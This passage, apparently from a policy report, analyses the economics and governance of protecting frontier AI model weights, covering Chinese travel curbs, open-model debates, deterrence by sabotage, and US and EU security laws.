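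### Travel limits

The Chinese government has acted more visibly to control AI experts than to protect weights. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The authorities choose whom to restrict based on strategic value rather than rank or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*.

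The limits tightened in September with a new regulation that lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that officials could define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list (黃, *怕都跑去美國？*, 2026).

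Travel limits protect know-how by making it harder for a foreign company to recruit a researcher or for a foreign agency to approach one at a conference. They don't stop a hacker from copying model weights in Hangzhou. Protecting know-how makes sense for a country whose companies publish their weights, because a researcher's knowledge of how to build the next model remains secret after the last one is public.

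RAND places strict rules on foreign travel at ISL4, its second-highest level for protecting algorithmic insights. No public evidence shows that Chinese developers have taken the cheaper measures at the lower levels, such as sharing sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. A company that restricts its researchers' travel but lets every employee read all its research could still lose its secrets through one hacked account.

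The limits also change who makes the decision. Premise 1 assumes that a developer weighs its own costs and losses, but officials impose these limits, while the companies and their staff bear the burden. They could have weaker ties with foreign researchers, and the companies could lose talented people who would rather work where they can travel freely.

### The debate over limits on open models

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi also called for greater awareness of risk, secure and controllable AI, and better safeguards against losing control of it. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

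In the weeks before the speech, China's commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The talks covered both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. It was unclear whether the restrictions would take effect, and they might apply only to future models. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported analysts' warnings that a change in regulation might be imminent.

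Chinese legal scholars have proposed regulating open-source technology in three tiers. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic open-source technology should only have to register it. Advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally have to keep the most sensitive technology closed, or open it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Cheung and Wang think the tiered approach is gaining support, but it has not become law.

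Webster expects Beijing to step in only if it sees a risk that it can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the benefits of openness. Political dissent is an unlikely trigger, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. A serious threat from hacking or biological weapons is more plausible. Officials may also feel they have time, since American companies will probably run into new dangers first.

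In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept the release of an open model as capable as Mythos. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Officials had not stopped Z.ai from publishing the model, either because they did not consider that ability too dangerous or because they had no process in place to stop the release in time.

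The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. Their own example still shows a gap of five months, counted from when Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But that gap is little reassurance when the follower publishes its weights. The committees add that someone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

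Limits on publication would give Chinese developers reason to protect their weights for much longer. A law against leaks could also strengthen that incentive. Suppose the small developer that publishes after two months faced $500 million in fines and lost business if someone stole its model before release. The $62 million security programme would then be worth $81 million instead of $6 million. The effect depends on whether officials punish the company for poor security or only the person who stole the model. Neither penalty would do much to deter a foreign intelligence agency.

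Restricting a model to domestic use would be difficult if many organisations still received the weights. By March 2025, 72 local agencies had adopted DeepSeek. If the government gave a secret model to that many agencies, and each had a 1% yearly chance of losing its copy, the chance of at least one leak would be about 52% a year. Officials would have to choose between letting agencies fully control their models and keeping those models away from foreign spies. Running the model from a few well-guarded data centres would be safer, but the agencies would again depend on a service that someone else could switch off.

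### The two countries compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Value at stake | High for closed flagships, which earn billions of dollars | Lower for most companies, and mainly before publication |
| Likely thieves | Foreign states, criminals and insiders; distillation by Chinese rivals | American intelligence, domestic rivals and criminals, though this is speculation |
| Release strategy | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed; Meta has changed course | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs; ByteDance doesn't; Alibaba has changed course |
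| Staff access | Anthropic describes some of its controls; outsiders can check little | No public figures; the state limits some employees' travel |
| State pressure | Occasional orders about who may use a model | Encouragement to publish, combined with travel limits and talk of restrictions |

Both governments have been more willing to control who can use or carry AI technology than to set rules for how well a company must protect its weights. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order would not have stopped someone who already had a way into Anthropic's network from stealing the weights.

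Nationality is only a rough guide to how much reason a company has to guard its weights. ByteDance has a popular closed model, so its incentive is probably closer to OpenAI's than to Moonshot's. Meta and Alibaba have switched between open and closed flagships, so each needs security that can protect a model it may decide to keep closed. The public knows far less about whether Chinese companies have that security than about whether American ones do.

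## Whether stronger weight security is worth its cost, and who should pay

Brundage defends weight security, but first sets out the case against spending heavily on it. The argument is that rivals will match a model within months, so keeping it secret gains little time; that a determined state will breach the defenses anyway; and that strict security slows research, so a company can lose its lead by trying to protect it.

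These claims reinforce one another in the developer's calculation. Suppose the developer in the running example has a four-month lead, and that its security programme slows research by 10% and cuts the yearly chance of theft by only five percentage points, because states can still break in. The programme would then cost $290 million and avert $40 million of expected loss.

Brundage gives two examples of how hard it is to keep states out. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government. Iran guarded its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz closely, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it. Brundage also thinks no company could accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring a security clearance for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American developers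 depend on.

The claims are less consistent than they seem, because a state that can wait four months for an equally good model has less reason to mount an expensive theft. If it tries anyway, it probably wants something a follower's model can't provide, such as a few months' advantage in hacking.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage accepts that companies can't protect everything at a tolerable cost, and proposes that they protect the weights of the most capable models and give up on protecting many algorithmic insights, because insights leak so easily.

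Few employees need to handle the weights directly, so a developer could keep them behind a narrow interface. The cables into the data centre would carry only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a review. Moving the weights out would require several people's consent. Brundage compares this to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which companies use constantly and routinely protect from theft, although some would be worth billions to a thief. The comparison shows that security and heavy use are compatible, but a key fits in a sealed device, while a frontier model needs at least a server full of chips.

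Brundage also wants companies, governments and philanthropists to share the cost of developing the tools. Priorities include confidential computing that works for full-sized models, and free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

Suppose shared tools halve the programme's direct cost to $25 million, and narrow interfaces reduce the slowdown from 5% to 2%. The total cost falls from $170 million to $73 million, and the programme needs a lead of about 2.4 months to pay for itself, instead of 5.7.

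Narrow interfaces and shared tools reduce costs however long the lead is. But guarding weights while letting insights leak makes commercial sense only if the developer keeps its lead despite the leaks. If rivals could use the insights to build an equally good model within weeks, the developer would lose very little from a stolen copy. Brundage answered this objection in 2025 by predicting that training runs would soon cost up to billions of dollars, and that American companies would pull further ahead if the government kept its chip controls. The gaps of four to eight months measured in mid-2026 are long enough to justify the cheaper programme, but not always the original one.

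Brundage has another answer, which doesn't depend on the lead. Some weights will need protection because a developer trained them on sensitive data or uses them for sensitive tasks. Security tools take years to develop, so it is worth starting work on them before anyone knows which models will need them.

### Keeping dangerous models out of more hands

Weight security also limits how many people obtain a dangerous model. A criminal gang can't train a frontier model, but it could run a stolen one. Each new holder has to guard its own copy. Suppose the developer's copy has a 5% yearly chance of reaching criminals. If a foreign state steals a second copy and guards it equally well, the yearly chance that criminals get at least one rises to almost 10%.

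One objection to stronger security is that open releases will soon give everyone a similar model. At the pace of 2026, security delays the spread of hacking ability by only four to seven months, though defenders can use that time. Security would protect the public for longer if governments stopped developers from publishing the most dangerous models, since criminals might then have no way to get one except by stealing it.

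Keeping out criminals takes roughly SL3 security, and this benefits the public even if the strongest intelligence agencies can still steal the weights. The objection that states always get in is therefore weaker here, and the proliferation argument supports SL3 at every frontier developer more firmly than SL5 at any of them.

Securing a model's weights doesn't stop its owner from misusing it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. Someone who is more concerned about misuse by developers than about theft may see little benefit in tighter secrecy, especially if it makes outside scrutiny harder.

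### Using the lead to slow down

A developer that is ahead can take extra time to make a model safer without letting a less careful rival overtake it. With a seven-month lead, it could spend three months on further tests and still release the model four months before anyone else had an equivalent. But if a rival stole the finished model on the first day of those tests, the rival could use it while the developer was still testing.

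This argument assumes that the developer would use its lead for caution, and nothing obliges it to. The leading American companies are also within about three months of one another, so one of them can't use the country's whole lead over China for caution unless the others slow down too. The delays Anthropic and OpenAI announced in November 2026 show that companies will sometimes give up time, but only weeks so far.

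Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead for military reasons, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. This goal conflicts with slowing down, because each month of caution reduces the military advantage. The goal also gives the country that is behind a strong reason to interfere.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts such interference and proposes using it as a deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked likely to give its owner dominance, which would discourage all of them from racing. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to attacks on data centres.

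On this view, security that could keep out a superpower is unrealistic and dangerous. A state that could no longer disrupt a rival's project with a cyberattack might bomb it instead. The paper's precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they disagree with advocates of SL5 much more than with advocates of SL3.

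Deterrence of this kind may not be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side needs to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Seeing enough could be difficult, because an important advance in AI may consist of a few lines of code. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main states already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to get the message. It also warns that stable deterrence could make misaligned AI more likely, because states would want systems that strongly favoured their own side, but it concedes that an unrestrained race also risks escalation.

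Even if MAIM works, it doesn't require developers to leave their weights easy to copy. Limiting outgoing data makes theft harder but leaves the data centre's power supply as exposed to sabotage as before. Measures such as fully isolated networks conflict more with MAIM because they keep out saboteurs as well as thieves.

### What each remedy would change

A government can influence a developer's spending by changing any term in the incentive formula. The table applies each remedy separately to the running example with a four-month lead, where the original programme is worth $120 million to the developer but costs $170 million, a loss of $50 million.

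| Remedy (invented figures unless stated) | Term it changes | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine for going without the programme (California's maximum per violation) | Adds a cost to doing nothing | Loses $49 million |
| $500 million liability for each theft | Loss from theft | Gains $25 million |
| Public money covers the $50 million for staff and equipment | Direct cost | Breaks even |
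| Publicly funded tools halve the slowdown | Cost of slower research | Gains $10 million |
| Intelligence agencies help to cut the chance of theft by 18 points instead of 15 | Fall in the chance of theft | Loses $26 million |
| Action against distillation lengthens the lead to eight months | Months of lead lost | Gains $70 million |
| A rule slows all close rivals equally | Cost of slower research | Gains $70 million |

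Action against distillation does well in this comparison, but it also makes stealing the weights more attractive. The last row shows why a company might welcome a rule it wouldn't follow alone. If the rule slows its closest rivals by the same amount, the company loses no ground to them. The benefit is smaller if the closest follower is a foreign company that the rule doesn't cover.

### What laws and proposals require

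California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from outsiders and insiders, but the law doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop.

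The law doesn't define "unreleased" either. If the word means "unpublished", the duty covers every closed model. If it means "not yet launched", the duty leaves out closed models that are already on sale, which are among the most valuable to a thief.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A foreign agency could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report it. The law therefore does little to fill the gap in the public record of thefts.

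*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only California's attorney general sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less in it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act described in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025) went further. It required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described both states' laws as requiring safety frameworks and reports on new models.

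Companies can choose to sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. The code exempts models from this security commitment if they are less capable than one that anyone can download, so each stronger open release exempts more closed models.

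In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law requiring developers to run a security programme covering weights, training systems and insider threats. They would test their defences regularly and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone was hurt. The proposal includes channels for reporting distillation to the agency and to other developers.

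Anthropic proposes fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a framework or failing to report incidents. The proposal doesn't include weak security among the grounds for these fines, or among the violations that would let the agency try to block a model. An honest developer with poor defences might therefore face little punishment unless legislators added a penalty for weak security.

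The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would fix two of the weaknesses in SB 53. It refers to "nonpublic" weights, which clearly includes closed models on sale, and treats any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident. It would also require a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. As in California, the company would write that framework itself, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it.

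Stricter rules may be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares measures up to June 2026, finds that states have passed modest laws that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills have failed. These modest laws can keep companies from abandoning their voluntary policies but add little security beyond what companies had already chosen.

### How large a penalty would have to be

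In the running example with a four-month lead, a penalty for theft would have to reach about $333 million to make the programme worthwhile, or about $667 million if only half of all thefts were discovered. Such a penalty would also give a company less reason to look for thefts, since it would pay only for the ones it found.

A penalty for missing safeguards avoids this problem, because an inspector can check for them before anything goes wrong. If inspectors were certain to notice the lack of a programme, a yearly fine of just over $50 million would be enough.

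If developers were liable to victims, they would count the public's losses directly when deciding how much to spend on security. But people harmed by a cyberattack would struggle to prove that the attacker used a particular stolen model, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer could pay.

### Lessons from nuclear power, chemicals and health care

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined security rules in several American industries and drew on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. In each industry, a government agency or industry group created the rules because it believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. The chemical industry is a clear example of how the public can lose more than the company from a security failure, since more than 89 million Americans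 live or work within two miles of a high-risk site.

The rules worked poorly when companies assessed their own compliance. The US health department first relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce its rules on patient data. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also certified their own security, but a 2019 audit found that some didn't even use multifactor authentication. The Defense Department now requires outside assessments for many of them.

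Audits need staff. The health department's rules cover more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had only 60 investigators. AI regulators would have an easier task because there are few frontier developers, so a small expert team could inspect each one closely.

Rules can also go out of date or lapse. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. Amodei worries about rules that miss the real dangers, and says that unimportant requirements can take up 95% of a company's effort to comply with its own safety policy. That is a reason for rules to specify which attackers a developer must stop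 and let the developer choose the methods. But Mitch and colleagues note that flexible rules are harder to inspect, because two auditors may disagree about what is good enough.

Nuclear regulators have a stronger sanction than fines because a plant can't operate without a licence. Mitch and colleagues outline a similar power for AI, which would let a regulator suspend training or deployment after severe or repeated violations. Fines for critical failures would start at $10 million and rise daily, perhaps up to 2% of annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, that cap would be about $1.3 billion, far more than the penalty needed in the running example.

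The study compares government-enforced standards with three lighter options: security conditions for selling to federal agencies, certification by an industry group, and voluntary cooperation. It rates government standards highest for security and compliance, but also most burdensome for industry. These ratings are judgements, because Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to establish which kind of rule had produced the best security. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

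### Small firms, incumbents and companies out of reach

Security rules cost small firms more in proportion to their size. A $50 million programme would take a tenth of a year's revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's recent annualised revenue. Mitch and colleagues report that security requirements have deterred some small businesses from defence work.

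Most of the AI proposals deal with this by exempting smaller companies, but the exemptions can also cover companies with dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's main duties apply only to developers that have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They would not apply to a laboratory that had spent billions on a powerful model but had no product to sell. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory, because high spending alone is enough.

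Large companies may support regulation because it hinders new competitors. Anthropic backed SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. Anthropic's support is consistent with that motive, but also with a sincere concern about safety. The exemptions make the first motive somewhat less likely, since a rule with a high revenue threshold does little to hinder a start-up until it reaches that threshold.

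The United States has little power over developers abroad, so a strict security duty that slowed American research by 5% would let Chinese followers catch up by about 0.6 months a year. A duty to protect secret weights also wouldn't stop a company from publishing them. If a developer were undecided, an expensive duty could even encourage it to publish, since that would end its obligation to keep the model secret. A government worried about the public loss would therefore have to decide which models companies may publish as well as how well they must guard the rest.

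### Who should pay

The second programme in the running example costs $200 million and saves the developer $96 million and everyone else $400 million. A grant of just over $104 million would persuade the developer to buy it. A legal duty would achieve the same protection at the developer's expense.

The advantage of making developers pay for security is that they must then consider its cost when deciding whether to build a dangerous model at all. A grant removes part of that cost and may pay for measures the company would have bought anyway. A company as rich as Anthropic has little need for public money to improve its security.

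Public money makes more sense for research and threat intelligence that many developers can use, because no single company receives the full benefit. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that agencies should look for foreign operations against AI developers and warn the companies quickly, through classified channels if necessary. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to government hackers to test their defences and to government background checks on staff.

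Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants much closer government involvement for the most dangerous models, including security clearances, state classification of the models and government-audited data centres. Arnold describes the spending as government co-investment. This could strengthen defences against states, which private companies can't be expected to defeat alone. But Brundage's objection about foreign researchers applies here too, and a grant can't make up for losing them.

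It would be reasonable for taxpayers to fund the shared tools and intelligence, and for developers to pay to install the defences and accept slower research, under rules whose compliance outsiders check. The research slowdown at SL5 is the hardest burden to assign. Nobody has measured it, and a government that required SL5 would be deciding how much of the country's lead to give up.
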